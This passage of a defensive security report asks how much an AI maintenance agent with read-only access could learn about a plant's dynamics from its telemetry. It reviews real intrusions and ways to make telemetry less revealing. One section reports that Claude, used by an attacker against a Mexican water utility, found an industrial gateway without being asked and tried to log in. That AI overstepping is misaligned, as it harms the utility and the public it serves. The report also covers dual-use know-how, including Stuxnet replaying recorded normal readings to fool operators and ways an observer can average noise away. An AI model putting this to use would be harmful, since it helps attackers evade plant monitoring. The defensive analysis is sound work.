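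Researchers could make the comparison safely on a simulated plant. They would give several agents built on the same model the same documents and the same limited control over the simulation, but only some of the agents would first read a long record of telemetry from the plant's normal operation. Researchers would then measure the telemetry's contribution by comparing how much damage the two groups caused, how reliably they caused it and how soon an operator would have noticed. Each group would need many runs, since the 30 runs in *ASPIRE* produced noticeably different models from identical data.

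The simulated plant would affect the result. The telemetry would appear worthless if a single command could wreck the plant, because both groups would succeed. If the plant's records included a dozen restarts and emergency stops, the telemetry might appear more valuable than it would be at a steadier site. Researchers would therefore have to vary how easily the plant can be wrecked and how many restarts and stops its records include, and also repeat the test without the documents.

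The same simulation could measure the benefit of letting agents read telemetry. Researchers could introduce faults, such as a worn bearing or a slow leak, and count how many the agents caught in time. They could then make the telemetry coarser, shorten its history or remove some of its signals, and compare how quickly the agents' abilities to warn and to do harm declined. If the ability to warn declined more slowly, an operator could restrict what the agents read without losing much early warning. If both declined together, the operator would have to decide how much risk to accept in exchange for early warning.

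## What intruders have collected from industrial sites

Real intrusions show whether people who may want to damage a plant think its operational data is worth stealing. If intruders usually ignored this data and went straight for the controls, a record of normal operation would probably be of little use to them. Intrusions cannot show how much the data would help someone damage the plant, because there is no comparable intruder who lacked it.

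### Alarm data and configurations taken in 2025

Most of the recent evidence comes from Dragos, an American company that sells security monitoring for operational technology (OT) and investigates intrusions. In its annual report, published in February 2026, Dragos said it was tracking 26 groups of intruders, 11 of them active in 2025. It concluded that some groups had moved from gaining access to industrial networks to studying how the processes work. The table gives its evidence for three of these groups.

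| Group | What Dragos observed | What Dragos inferred |
|---|---|---|
| AZURITE | Copied alarm data, controller configurations, network diagrams and process information from engineering workstations | Preparation for attacks in a future conflict |
| VOLTZITE | Extracted configuration files and alarm data from engineering workstations after entering US pipeline operations | Interest in what would make a process shut down |
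| KAMACITE | Scanned industrial devices in the United States that were reachable from the internet, from March to July 2025 | Mapping of entire control loops |

AZURITE behaved the most like a read-only agent. Engineers program a plant's controllers from an engineering workstation, so an intruder who controls the workstation can often change how the plant runs. But Dragos had not seen the group manipulate, stop or modify any OT software, according to Cyber Daily's *3 new OT threats came to the fore in 2025* (2026). The group took only information already on the machines.

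Alarm limits, controller settings and configuration files can fill gaps that measurements leave, and so add to what Green and colleagues call process comprehension.

Dragos considers it "highly likely" that AZURITE was preparing for offensive operations. Dragos' *AZURITE*, a profile of the group, advises defenders to treat its presence in an OT network as preparation for destruction. Dragos' *Launched*, which announced the annual report, describes the stolen material as "only useful for disrupting operations". That claim is too strong, because a competitor could learn from a controller's configuration how to run a process better, and AZURITE's targets include car makers, drug companies and defence contractors, all of which have trade secrets. Alarm data would interest a competitor less, so preparation for sabotage is plausible, but the thefts alone cannot confirm it.

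VOLTZITE's choice of data seems closer to a search for weak points. Dragos reports the group's interest in shutdowns as an observation, but presumably inferred it from the files the group took. Dragos's chief executive, Robert M. Lee, also suggested that the leaders of such groups might be telling them to prepare to use their access within a year. In CSO Online's *State-affiliated hackers set up for critical OT attacks* (2026), Lee calls this "a reasonable assessment" and does not claim to have seen such orders.

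KAMACITE did its "mapping" by active probing. It sent requests to devices and recorded their replies, which creates traffic that a defender could notice. According to Help Net Security's *OT teams are losing the time advantage against industrial threat actors*, the group scanned operator screens, motor drives, power meters and remote gateways, and Dragos found no evidence that it broke into any of them. Dragos inferred the mapping from the types of device and the order in which the group scanned them. The devices together resemble a control loop, in which an operator gives a command, a drive runs a motor and a meter measures the effect.

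A scan can reveal which make of drive a site uses, and an intruder could then look up the drive's data sheet. The scan does not reveal how long the motor takes to reach full speed or what happens when its load changes. KAMACITE may therefore have learned what equipment some control loops contain, but nothing in Dragos's account suggests that the group learned their dynamics.

The same caution applies to the other two groups. Dragos lists "process information" among the material AZURITE took, which could include past measurements, but most of the items it names are settings, diagrams and alarm data. The 2025 incidents are good evidence that intruders want to understand industrial sites, but much weaker evidence that anyone has taken a long record of telemetry and fitted a model to it.

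### Collection as a goal of its own

Security specialists already treat gathering operational data as a distinct part of an attack. MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains ATT&CK, a public knowledge base of how attackers behave. The version for industrial systems groups attackers' actions under twelve goals, called tactics. MITRE's *Collection* (2018) describes one of these goals as gathering "data of interest and domain knowledge" about an industrial environment.

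MITRE separates Collection from Discovery, in which an attacker looks for targets, and from the tactics for impairing a process or causing damage. By these definitions, KAMACITE's scanning looks more like Discovery, and AZURITE's copying of alarm data is Collection. According to MITRE, collected data can help an attacker plan, carry out and revise an attack, so reading can contribute both before an attack begins and during it.

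MITRE's tactics do not have to occur in a fixed order, and MITRE notes that attackers often collect data during Discovery. Collection can involve more than read-only access, because some of its techniques for intercepting network traffic would also let an attacker alter that traffic. MITRE documents in its knowledge base that attackers try to collect data, but does not estimate how much the data helps them.

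The *ICS Cyber Kill Chain*, published by Michael Assante and Lee in 2015, does divide an attack into successive stages. Stage 1 is the intrusion, and Stage 2 is the development, testing and execution of an attack on the control system. Dragos moved VOLTZITE up to Stage 2 because the group had manipulated workstation software to extract configurations and alarm data. AZURITE took similar data, but Cyber Daily reports that it is not believed to have Stage 2 capabilities. Two groups can therefore know much the same about a plant and still be rated differently, so an operator who judged the danger by stage alone might underestimate what an intruder had learned just by reading data.

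### Stuxnet's recording of normal operation

Stuxnet, the malware that targeted Iran's uranium-enrichment plant at Natanz, is the best-documented case of attackers using a recording of normal operation. Its discovery in 2010 led researchers to an older version, which McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues analysed for the security company Symantec in *Stuxnet 0.5* (2013). This version interfered with the valves controlling gas flow through the plant's centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium.

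Before attacking, the malware waited for the process to settle into a steady state, which could take about thirty days. It then took 21 snapshots, one second apart, of the signals passing into and out of a controller. During the attack it replayed them so that operators and alarm systems would receive normal readings.

Those 21 seconds would have been nearly useless for learning the plant's dynamics, because the malware deliberately waited until the process was steady. For deception, however, a steady recording was ideal, because the end of each repetition would match the start of the next. Steady operation may therefore protect a plant from a reader who wants a model, while making it easier for an attacker to hide behind an old recording. (McDonald and colleagues also refer to "system identification" at this point, but they mean checking that the malware had reached the right plant.)

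The researchers found the recording and replay functions in the code, which leaves little doubt about what those functions were for. They did not observe the attack at Natanz and could not establish whether it succeeded.

It is much less clear how the attackers learned enough about the plant to design the rest of the attack. Symantec's earlier *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (2010) suggested that they would first have needed the control system's design documents, which an insider or earlier malware might have stolen, but it labelled this as speculation. A year later, the US government's industrial security team, ICS-CERT, warned in *W32.DUQU* (2011) about Duqu, malware that gathered information from companies, including makers of industrial control systems. The report passed on Symantec's view that the attackers wanted design documents for use in a future attack. This view was also an inference, based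 on the information gathering that investigators had observed.

*To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) argues that the attackers could not have learned what they needed just by analysing network traffic and computer configurations at Natanz. The details of the attack suggested to Langner that someone behind it knew the plant extremely well. Langner also concluded that the attackers must have tested their work on a functioning set of centrifuges containing real uranium gas, because empty centrifuges would have responded quite differently.

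If Langner is right, the most sophisticated known attack on an industrial process depended on far more than telemetry. Even with good plans of the plant, the attack's designers had to experiment, because no record of normal operation would have shown how the centrifuges behaved under abnormal pressure. They apparently built a copy of the plant and created those conditions in it. Few attackers could afford to do that for an enrichment plant, although a simulator might be enough for simpler equipment.

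The attackers' knowledge could also go out of date. Langner notes that the valve attack depended on exact details of the plant's layout and that Iran later changed some of them, including the number of centrifuges in each group. Those changes would have made the attack useless.

The later version of Stuxnet, which changed the centrifuges' speeds, did not replay a recording. Langner explains that rotor speed stays constant in normal operation, so a display that had stopped updating would have looked normal. The attackers therefore needed less information to hide a change in a normally constant quantity than in one that varies.

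Langner warned against concluding that only governments could carry out such attacks. Natanz was secret and unusual, whereas many power stations and chemical plants use standard designs and equipment from a few suppliers. This partly conflicts with Green and colleagues' point that an attacker must learn each site from scratch. An attacker could probably reuse much of what they know about standard equipment, but would probably still have to learn each site's pipes, loads and settings.

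### Six months inside Ukrainian power companies

On 23 December 2015, attackers cut power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian distribution companies. The US government later attributed the attack to the Russian state. Power returned within hours, and the attack did little physical damage, but the companies were still running substations by hand more than two months later, according to CyOTE (2025), a case study from a US national laboratory.

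E-ISAC and SANS's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) provides much of the public evidence about how the attackers prepared. (E-ISAC shares security information among North American electricity companies, and SANS is a training institute.) The attackers appear to have entered the power companies' networks more than six months before the power cut. They cut the power by using the companies' own control software to open circuit breakers at 27 or more substations.

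E-ISAC and SANS inferred from the quality of the attack that the attackers had studied their targets. The three companies used different control software, yet the attackers could operate all of it. They struck all three within half an hour of one another and had prepared to disable equipment that would have helped restore power. This evidence makes careful study very likely, but nobody reported observing it.

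It is also uncertain what data, if any, the attackers took. E-ISAC and SANS state in one passage of their report that there was not enough information to tell whether the attackers removed any, but in a later passage on defence they state as a fact that the attackers did. CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* says only that the attack "probably" followed extensive reconnaissance. Its investigators interviewed staff at six Ukrainian organisations but could not independently examine the technical evidence.

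The attackers had to learn how to use the software, which substations they could reach and what the companies would need for recovery. They did not need a model of how the grid's voltage and frequency respond to a disturbance, because opening the breaker that supplies a town cuts its power, and an operator's screen shows where the breaker is. The case shows that knowing a site helps attackers, but it offers little evidence that learning system dynamics contributed to the damage.

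After the attack, CISA advised operators to enforce "monitoring only" access with a data diode, a device that physically lets data flow in only one direction, rather than rely on "read only" settings in software. An intruder with stolen credentials may be able to change those settings but cannot reverse a diode. However, whoever receives the data can still study it.

### An AI model recognises a water utility's gateway

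In January 2026, an unidentified attacker broke into the office network of the water and drainage utility that serves Monterrey, Mexico, as part of a larger campaign against Mexican government organisations. Researchers at Gambit Security recovered a large collection of the attacker's materials and asked Dragos to help analyse the part about the utility. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes more than 350 items, most of them malicious scripts that AI models had written.

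The attacker used Anthropic's Claude for most of the technical work and OpenAI's GPT models to process the collected data. While exploring the office network, Claude found a server running an industrial gateway, which connects plant equipment to office systems. It identified the gateway as likely to be important and tried to log in. The attacker had not asked it to look for industrial systems, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion*.

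Every attempt to log in failed, and the attacker moved on to stealing data elsewhere. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker had reached any control systems or gained any view of the utility's operations. Claude therefore had no pump readings to learn the waterworks' behaviour from. The case shows that an AI model could recognise an industrial target, but it is not evidence that the model could learn a plant's dynamics.

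Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* concludes that the attacker had no meaningful knowledge of OT and that the AI provided it. An AI model can therefore supply some of the knowledge that an adversary used to need before an attack. With that help, an unskilled attacker who obtained a utility's records might get further with them today than one could have ten years ago.

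Dragos judged in a report that AI models were not giving attackers new capabilities specific to industrial systems. WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* (2026) dates that report to 6 May, five months before Booz Allen described models moving equipment in its test laboratory. The judgement may still hold for real intrusions, but it no longer reliably describes what current models can do.

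### Disruption without much knowledge

Many attackers have disrupted industrial sites without understanding the processes there. Dragos counted 119 groups that attacked industrial organisations in 2025 with ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays. These groups affected about 3,300 organisations, more than two-thirds of them manufacturers. Dragos saw significant disruption to operations in every operational technology (OT) ransomware case it helped investigate that year.

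These groups can stop a factory by encrypting the servers that run its monitoring and control software. The pumps and motors still work, but the operators can no longer see or control them. Having a year of recorded tank levels would do little to make such an attack worse.

Attackers used similarly crude methods against energy sites in Poland in December 2025. CSO Online reports that they struck a combined heat and power plant and about 30 wind and solar farms. They got in through internet-facing devices that still had default passwords, then destroyed data and corrupted the software in some equipment. Operators could no longer monitor or control the sites. Dragos attributed the attack, with moderate confidence, to ELECTRUM, a group that works with KAMACITE and that Dragos also blames for the power cuts in Ukraine. An experienced group may therefore choose a simple method when the target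 is poorly protected.

These attacks support the argument that crude interference can do great harm by itself. An operator whose gateway still has its default password has a more urgent problem than what a maintenance agent may read. Learning a system's dynamics would matter more to an attacker who wanted to cause slow, hidden damage, as Stuxnet's creators apparently did. Such attacks seem to be much rarer, although a successful one might be mistaken for an ordinary equipment failure.

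### How far to trust the incident record

In most of these cases, the intruders had more than read access. AZURITE could use engineering workstations, and VOLTZITE manipulated the software on them. The attackers in Ukraine could operate breakers, and Stuxnet took over controllers. The intruders' data collection suggests that they valued information even when they could already interfere, or expected to be able to soon. An AI agent with truly read-only access would lack the ability to interfere that most of these intruders had.

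A maintenance agent could still hold much of the information that AZURITE sought. An intruder who got into the agent's stored data could copy that information without accessing any engineering workstations.

The sources are also not fully independent of one another. Cyber Daily, CSO Online and Help Net Security all base their accounts of 2025 on the Dragos report, as does SecurityWeek in its description of AZURITE. Lee also co-wrote the E-ISAC and SANS analysis and helped to devise the *ICS Cyber Kill Chain*. Lee has unusual experience of such incidents, but agreement between these accounts is not independent confirmation. Outsiders can check little of the evidence on the 2025 groups, because Dragos rarely publishes technical details about the groups it tracks. It says it withholds them to avoid spreading the methods.

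Dragos also has a commercial interest in the subject. It sells monitoring, and one of its white papers cites the mapping of control loops as a reason to adopt that kind of monitoring. This does not make its observations false, and in the Monterrey case it reported that the attempt had failed and cautioned against hype about AI. The commercial interest is a stronger reason to doubt Dragos's claims about what intruders intend than its reports of which files they copied.

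The record also underrepresents quiet copying, because incidents that stop production are much more likely to come to light. Dragos' *OT Threat Landscape 2026* estimates that fewer than one in ten OT networks have meaningful monitoring. In 30 per cent of the cases Dragos investigated in 2025, the first sign of trouble was somebody noticing something odd in operations. In many of those cases, nobody had collected the data needed to tell whether an intruder was responsible.

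## Experiments in making telemetry less revealing

An operator who lets an agent read a plant's telemetry can make it less revealing by averaging the readings, releasing them late, leaving some out or adding noise. Other defences alter the plant itself or give intruders false data. All of these defences make the data less useful or the plant more expensive to run. A defence is worthwhile only if it hinders learning the system dynamics more than it hinders ordinary work, but some hinder ordinary work more.

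### Averages, delays and missing signals

Averaging hides events that are short compared with the averaging period. Take the two heated rooms that both stay at 20 degrees with the heater at 4, one well insulated and the other draughty. If the heater cuts out for one step and then comes back on, the average temperature over the following steps falls by these amounts:

| Steps averaged | Fall in well-insulated room (degrees) | Fall in draughty room (degrees) |
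|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 1.64 | 2.69 |
| 20 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

A reader can easily tell the draughty room from the other using individual temperature readings, but not using a hundred-step average. The draughty room cools twice as far but recovers about twice as quickly, so its total temperature shortfall is about the same. Averaging hides the dynamics only if the averaging period is much longer than the time the system takes to recover.

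The hundred-step average still shows slow deterioration. If the first room's heat loss doubled, its average temperature would eventually fall from 20 degrees to 10. A maintenance agent could still warn of gradual wear, but it would miss faults that last only a few steps.

Averages protect less when a reader can combine several of them. Suppose one dashboard shows hourly averages that start on the hour, and another shows hourly averages that start on the half-hour. A reader who knows the average for any one half-hour, perhaps from a night when the readings were steady, can work out the next by subtraction, and then the one after that. Rounding errors build up, but the reader still gets finer data than either dashboard shows. A rolling average that updates at every step reveals even more, because each change in it depends only on the newest reading and the one that just dropped out.

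Delay is a weaker defence. A month's delay doesn't change the data, so a reader can still fit the same model a month later. Delay does hide the plant's current state, which someone might need to decide when to interfere, but it hides the dynamics only if they change before the data comes out. How much delay a monitoring agent can tolerate depends on the fault. Yesterday's data is enough to track a bearing that wears out over months, but not to catch a burst pipe in time.

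Leaving out the commands hides the heater's effect, but not how fast the room cools. A reader can still see the well-insulated room go from 20 degrees to 18 and then 16.2 when the heater stays off. The second fall is 0.9 times the first, so a is 0.9. Without the commands, the maintenance agent also can't tell whether the room is cooling because of a fault or because somebody turned the heating down.

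Withholding some sensor readings may hide nothing. Lakshminarayana, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Survey of Moving Target Defense in Power Grids*, note that a subset of a power grid's measurements is enough to determine its whole state. Anyone who knew the grid's layout could use this redundancy to work out the missing readings.

### Random noise

Noise makes each reading less reliable, but a reader can average it away over many readings. Suppose the operator adds an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1 degree to every released temperature. When the heater goes off, the next reading should be about 18 in the well-insulated room and 16 in the draughty one. A reader who picks the nearer value after one such event will choose the wrong room about 16 per cent of the time. The average of the readings from 25 events has a standard deviation of 0.2 degrees, so a reader who uses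 it will be wrong less than once in a million times.

A reader who uses least squares without correcting for the added noise might do worse. The method predicts each reading from the one before, and noise in the earlier reading makes the connection between them look weaker than it is. If the added noise is as large as the temperature's natural variation, the estimate of a in the well-insulated room settles near 0.45 instead of 0.9, however long the record. A reader who knows how much noise the operator adds can correct for this with standard statistical methods.

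This makes independent noise a poor defence for a maintenance feed. An agent warning of a sudden fault must rely on the last few readings, whereas an agent learning fixed dynamics can use a year of them, so the noise harms early warning more than learning. An operator can reduce this harm by adding noise only to the copy that leaves the plant and running urgent alarms on the exact readings, much as Intel's processors keep exact energy figures for their own power control. The external agent would then handle only slower tasks, such as forecasting wear.

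### A perturbation designed to mislead

An error that takes the same form every time does not average out. In *Gradient-Based Defensive Poisoning Against System Identification Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems*, Fernandes, Cecílio and colleagues (2026) designed such errors to corrupt the model that an observer learns. They simulated the same motor and controller that De Sá, Carmo and Machado simulated in 2016. The setpoint switched at random between zero and one radian per second, which gave the data plenty of excitation.

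The observer made ten 60-second recordings of the commands and speeds, at 50 readings a second, and used them to train a neural network to predict the motor's speed. With no defence, 30 networks trained this way had an average mean squared error of 1.6 × 10⁻⁵, equivalent to a typical error of 0.004 radians per second, or 0.4 per cent of the running speed.

To design the perturbation, the defender trained 30 networks on the same kind of data. For each speed reading in the two seconds after a setpoint change, the defender calculated which direction of shift would increase the networks' prediction errors, and how sensitive the errors were to the shift. Averaging these results over the 30 networks gave one pattern of changes, which the defender could use against a network it had never seen. Fernandes and colleagues scaled the pattern to four sizes, with peaks between 5 and 20 per cent of the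 running speed. At each size they tried keeping all the changes, only the largest half, or only the largest quarter, which made twelve versions.

The observer then trained new networks on the altered recordings, and the researchers tested them on clean data, recording each network's largest error in a two-second simulation. They repeated the test with Gaussian noise and with a signal that jumped at random between two levels, both of the same overall strength as the designed perturbation. Across the twelve versions, the designed perturbation caused a median of 2.14 times as much error as the Gaussian noise and 2.42 times as much as the two-level noise. Larger perturbations generally had a greater advantage over the noise, and altering only a quarter of the readings worked nearly as well as altering them all.

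The perturbation also misled N4SID, a standard method of fitting linear models, although the researchers had not designed it to do so. The median gains were 9.08 over Gaussian noise and 8.52 over two-level noise, larger ratios than for the networks. N4SID's errors were still generally smaller than the networks', and random noise hardly affected it, perhaps because it assumed a linear model of the same order as the simulated motor.

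The gains for neural networks may be somewhat overstated. The researchers excluded eight networks with extremely large errors, all trained on data with random noise. Random noise had harmed the observer's model most in those cases. The defender's networks also had the same design and training procedure as the observer's, which a real defender could not assume.

An observer could not remove the perturbation by averaging many start-ups, because it is the same in each. Fernandes and colleagues warn, however, that averaging could make it stand out. An observer who knew roughly how such a motor should behave might then notice that something was wrong. The researchers did not test this or measure whether an attack based on the corrupted model would be easier to detect.

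They intend the method for decoys rather than working plants, where altered readings could affect the physical process. A defender could invent any data for a decoy, but a subtle change keeps the imitation believable. Decoys can also be cheap. Lakshminarayana and colleagues cite a system in which one industrial computer imitates more than 200 substation devices, though they consider such technology for power grids immature.

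Decoys can mislead an intruder who does not know which equipment is real. They offer little protection against an authorised maintenance agent, because it has to read data from the real plant. If the operator altered that data in the same way, the agent would learn a false model of the motor and might miss faults or report false ones.

### What differential privacy protects

The perturbation of Fernandes and colleagues comes with no guarantee against an observer who uses a different method. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, offers a guarantee that holds whatever the reader's method, skill or prior knowledge. Let M be a procedure that releases data with some randomness in it, and let D and D′ be two databases that differ only in one person's data. The procedure is differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible releases,

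Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The number ε limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any release, and δ allows a small chance of exceeding that limit. When both are small, a reader of the release can hardly tell whether the database contained one person's true data or something else.

Suppose an electricity company publishes the total power drawn by 1,000 homes, which use about 1 kilowatt each and never more than 10. One home can change the total by at most 10 kilowatts. With δ = 0 and ε = 0.5, the company can meet the definition by adding noise with an average size of 10/0.5 = 20 kilowatts. The noise hides any single home's power use but changes the total by only about 2 per cent, so the company can still use the total to match supply to demand.

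The guarantee also covers readers who combine many releases, but each release then needs more noise. In the simplest accounting, the values of ε for successive releases add up. If the company publishes 24 hourly totals and wants ε to be 0.5 for the whole day, each total needs noise averaging 480 kilowatts, nearly half the true figure. More refined methods can reduce the noise, but they cannot allow unlimited accurate releases about the same person.

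In control systems, differential privacy can protect one household on a grid, one driver in a traffic network or a single event in a log. It is useful because it normally preserves the patterns in how the whole system behaves. Someone reading an electricity company's totals could therefore still learn when demand peaks and how quickly it responds to cold weather.

To hide a plant's dynamics with differential privacy, a designer would have to treat two different plants, such as the well-insulated and draughty rooms, as the neighbouring databases. This has the same problem as noninterference, because a maintenance agent has to tell the two rooms' logs apart to notice failing insulation. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0, any test with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent can detect the change at most 1.65 per cent of the time, which is hardly better than the 1 per cent the agent would achieve by raising alarms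 at random.

The conflict can be less complete when the operator wants to hide one feature of a plant and monitor another. Fernandes and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Campbell and colleagues that applies differential privacy to a network's parameters. The method adds Gaussian noise to the inputs to protect the matrix that describes how the network's parts are connected. An operator could perhaps hide these connections while leaving wear visible, if the two affect the readings differently. This wouldn't work in the heated room, where *a* is both the secret and the sign of the fault.

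### Changing the plant while somebody learns it

A moving-target defence keeps the readings accurate but changes the system itself, so a learned model goes out of date. In *A Moving Target Approach for Identifying Malicious Sensors in Control Systems*, Weerakkody and Sinopoli (2016) proposed switching a plant among several sets of dynamics in an order that only the defender knows. A random number generator could produce the order, with its secret starting value acting like an encryption key.

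The researchers simulated a system with 15 state variables and ten sensors that switched at random among seven sets of dynamics every 30 steps. The adversary falsified five sensors and knew all seven sets, but had to guess which was in use. The defender detected the attack in two steps and identified all five false sensors within ten. An adversary given the true order of the dynamics could make the defender's estimate of the system's state very wrong while every reading looked normal.

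The simulation shows that an attacker's outdated knowledge can expose an attack, but it does not test the defence against an adversary who reads the telemetry. Weerakkody and Sinopoli assumed that the adversary could see neither the plant's inputs nor its true outputs, and left to future work the case of an adversary who observes and identifies the system. The defence switches among seven sets of dynamics and holds each for 30 steps, partly so that the defender can tell them apart. Over 1,000 changes, each set would return about 140 times, so a patient reader might learn to recognise all seven.

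In normal operation, their robust method of estimating the system's state was nearly as accurate as the best possible estimator, with a mean squared error of 23.4 against 22.9. But they ignored the changes that the plant's controller would need whenever the dynamics switched.

Griffioen, Weerakkody and Sinopoli (2019), in *A Moving Target Defense for Securing Cyber-Physical Systems*, acknowledged that changing a plant's parameters can make the plant harder to control. They also described a design that leaves the plant unchanged and connects it to an extra system whose dynamics change randomly. In their simulation of four water tanks, the extra system could be a tub of variable length and width into which the tanks drain. An adversary who disturbs the tanks also disturbs the tub, and cannot convincingly fake the tub's readings.

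This design does not reduce control performance, but it does not hide the plant's dynamics either. Griffioen and colleagues assume that the adversary already knows those dynamics, and use the tub only to catch interference. They distort the tub's readings to make the tub's dynamics harder to learn, but the distortion is close to zero in normal operation, when a read-only agent would be collecting its data. They also note that a system's parameters are easier to identify the longer they stay the same.

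Changing the controller instead of the plant can even help a reader. In their review of attacks that learn, de Sá and colleagues mention controllers that switch between settings as one of the few known ways to hinder learning, which they call "still little researched". Switching can confuse a reader who fits a single model to the whole record. But a reader who analyses each setting separately may learn more than from a fixed controller, as in the example of the retuned reactor controller.

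Power grid operators can create a moving target by installing devices that alter the reactance of transmission lines, a property that affects how power divides among them. Each change makes an adversary's model of the grid less accurate, but it also moves the grid away from its cheapest settings, which increases power losses or generating costs and may affect voltage stability. Lakshminarayana and colleagues report that complete protection against attacks based on an old model requires at least twice as many lines and twice as many meters as the grid has state variables. Most real grids have too few lines, meters or devices, so their operators could achieve only partial protection.

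One analysis in the survey suggests that changing a power grid every few hours is frequent enough. A motor would need much faster changes, since De Sá, Carmo and Machado's observer learned a motor's dynamics from two seconds of data. To save money, some researchers propose changing the grid only after a detector raises an alarm. This would be useless against someone who only reads telemetry, because reading sets off no alarm and the grid would stay unchanged while they learned its dynamics.

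In 2024, Lakshminarayana and colleagues wrote that real-world demonstrations of altering line reactance for security were still lacking. Researchers had not adequately studied how the changes would disturb voltage and frequency in the short term, how much they would wear out equipment, or whether grid operators would accept them. *BALLAST* (2026), a design for industrial control, notes that one earlier moving-target scheme remains expensive to integrate with old hardware and that another focused on network delay rather than keeping the process safe during a change.

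Mukherjee and Adetola (2021), in *A Secure Learning Control Strategy via Dynamic Camouflaging for Unknown Dynamical Systems*, measured how much disguising a plant's dynamics hinders an owner who is also learning them. The owner deliberately excites the plant to find the best controller, which is when an eavesdropper could learn most. During this phase, the owner adds a hidden, time-varying influence to the plant and records it, so only the owner can allow for its effect.

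On a simulated network of six connected units, the owner found the same controller with the camouflage as without it, to four decimal places. On a model power grid with four generators, most of the controller's numbers closely matched the ideal ones and a few were off by 2 to 3 per cent, with no visible loss of performance. The owner needed eight seconds of data from the grid instead of five.

The benefit of camouflage is less certain than its drawbacks. Mukherjee and Adetola assumed that the eavesdropper would learn a particular wrong model, and did not fit one to the camouflaged data. In the six-unit test, the hidden influence oscillated around nearly zero, so an eavesdropper with a long enough record might average much of it away. The learning phase in that test lasted only two seconds, about a third of one oscillation, but an eavesdropper could record many oscillations at a plant that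 relied on such camouflage for months.

### Agents that choose their own methods

All these experiments tested defences against a fixed algorithm or an adversary with assumed behaviour. An AI agent like the one in *ASPIRE* can try several kinds of model, plot the data and change its approach when the results look odd. It might align the data from a hundred motor start-ups, notice the repeated pattern that Fernandes and colleagues warn about and discard the affected readings. It might equally accept the pattern as a real feature of the motor and explain it with a plausible equation. The error of a neural network with a fixed method doesn't show which of these an agent would do.

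The same experiments give little evidence of how much early warning a maintenance agent would lose. Fernandes and colleagues measured only the observer's errors. Mukherjee and Adetola measured the accuracy of a controller, which can stay almost perfect even when a small leak goes unnoticed.

A defence tested on telemetry alone can also be less effective against an agent that has documents about the system. For example, an agent that knew the heater's effect from a data sheet could calculate the withheld heater settings from the temperatures.

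## Deciding what an AI agent may read

An operator who does not want to distort a maintenance agent's data can still choose how much of it to give the agent. Opening the whole historian is quickest, but it is safer to start from the agent's task and add each kind of data only if the task needs it.

Government agencies already recommend something similar for people. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre wrote guidance on documenting OT with agencies in six other countries (UK NCSC, 2025). It advises operators to record the purpose of all the OT information they hold, who may access it and how long they keep it, and to give access only to users whose role requires it. According to the guidance, information about "process dynamics" helps attackers understand a target, and set-point limits help them cause an effect in it.

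### Signals, detail and history

An agent should get the signals in which a fault appears, plus those it needs to interpret them. For a worn bearing, these might be the pump's vibration and its load, since vibration also changes with load. Any further signal may let the agent work out something about the system that it couldn't from the others. Ceccato and colleagues could not tell from their logs whether two tanks were connected, but a flow meter between the tanks would probably have shown whether they were.

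Withholding a signal achieves little if the agent can calculate it from the signals it is allowed to read. An operator can check this on stored data by trying to predict each withheld signal from the allowed ones. If the predictions are accurate, the operator must either withhold more signals or accept that the agent effectively has the withheld one.

How much detail is safe depends on how fast the process moves. One-minute averages would hide most of a motor's two-second start-up, but almost nothing about a tank that takes 27 minutes to fill. The operator should choose the coarsest averages that still let the agent find the faults it is meant to find, then check which parts of the plant move slowly enough to remain visible. Delaying the data by a day does little harm when the fault is slow wear, but it hides only the plant's current state, so the agent can still learn the dynamics.

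When deciding how much history to give the agent, the operator should consider which events that history contains. If the agent only needs to track wear, the operator can send readings from steady running and leave out starts, stops and emergency shutdowns. The agent could still infer from the gaps when the pumps start and stop, and it could compare steady periods to learn how pressure depends on load. But it would have much less evidence of how fast the station responds.

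Some faults appear mainly while a machine starts or stops. For these, the operator may be able to tell the agent how much a reading has changed without giving it the reading itself. With the heater off, the well-insulated room loses 10 per cent of its warmth at each step and the draughty one 20 per cent. If software inside the building reported only that heat loss had doubled since last year, the agent could warn of failing insulation without learning how fast the room cools, because heat loss could have doubled in either room. This works less well if the agent also has design documents that give the original figure. The software can also report only the changes that somebody thought to measure.

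### Commands, labels and alarm limits

Commands let a reader connect causes with effects, so they should stay out of the feed unless the agent has to judge how equipment responds. For example, an agent that looks for sticking valves needs to know when the controller sent a command to move a valve, but one that tracks bearing wear can work without commands if it gets only readings taken during steady operation. Replacing exact commands with an "on" or "off" flag may hide very little, because a single-speed pump has no other commands. Controller settings need particular care because they can help a reader separate the plant's own behaviour from the controller's.

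Labels stay useful for a long time. *Principles of operational technology cyber security*, from the Australian Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of knowing that address 1250 is a circuit breaker. Such facts are unlikely to change within five years and may hold for 20 or more, whereas a model fitted to a pump becomes less accurate as the pump wears. An agent usually needs to know that a number is a temperature, but not the sensor's address or its place on the piping diagram. The operator can call the machine "pump A" and keep the list matching names to machines inside the plant. This makes it harder to connect a model with a particular machine, but it will not prevent modelling, since Derner and colleagues' agent modelled equipment about as well without names and units.

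Alarm limits and safety logic describe conditions that a well-run plant avoids, so its measurements do not cover them. Intruders copied alarm data in 2025. A maintenance agent rarely needs the exact limits, so software in the plant can compare each reading with its limit and report only whether the two are close. An agent that sees 78 degrees reported as normal and 80 as close can still tell roughly where the threshold lies, but reports of close readings should be rare in a well-run plant.

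### Combined datasets

Judging each dataset separately would miss what an agent could learn by combining them. The UK's NCSC uses the term "latent intelligence" for what an attacker can do with combined information but not with the separate pieces. It advises operators to consider both the data available now and what future data-sharing arrangements might add. Microsoft describes an agent with access to email, files, a ticketing system and a code repository. Each connection may look low-risk, but the agent can correlate data across all of them, so Microsoft recommends reviewing an agent's permissions together.

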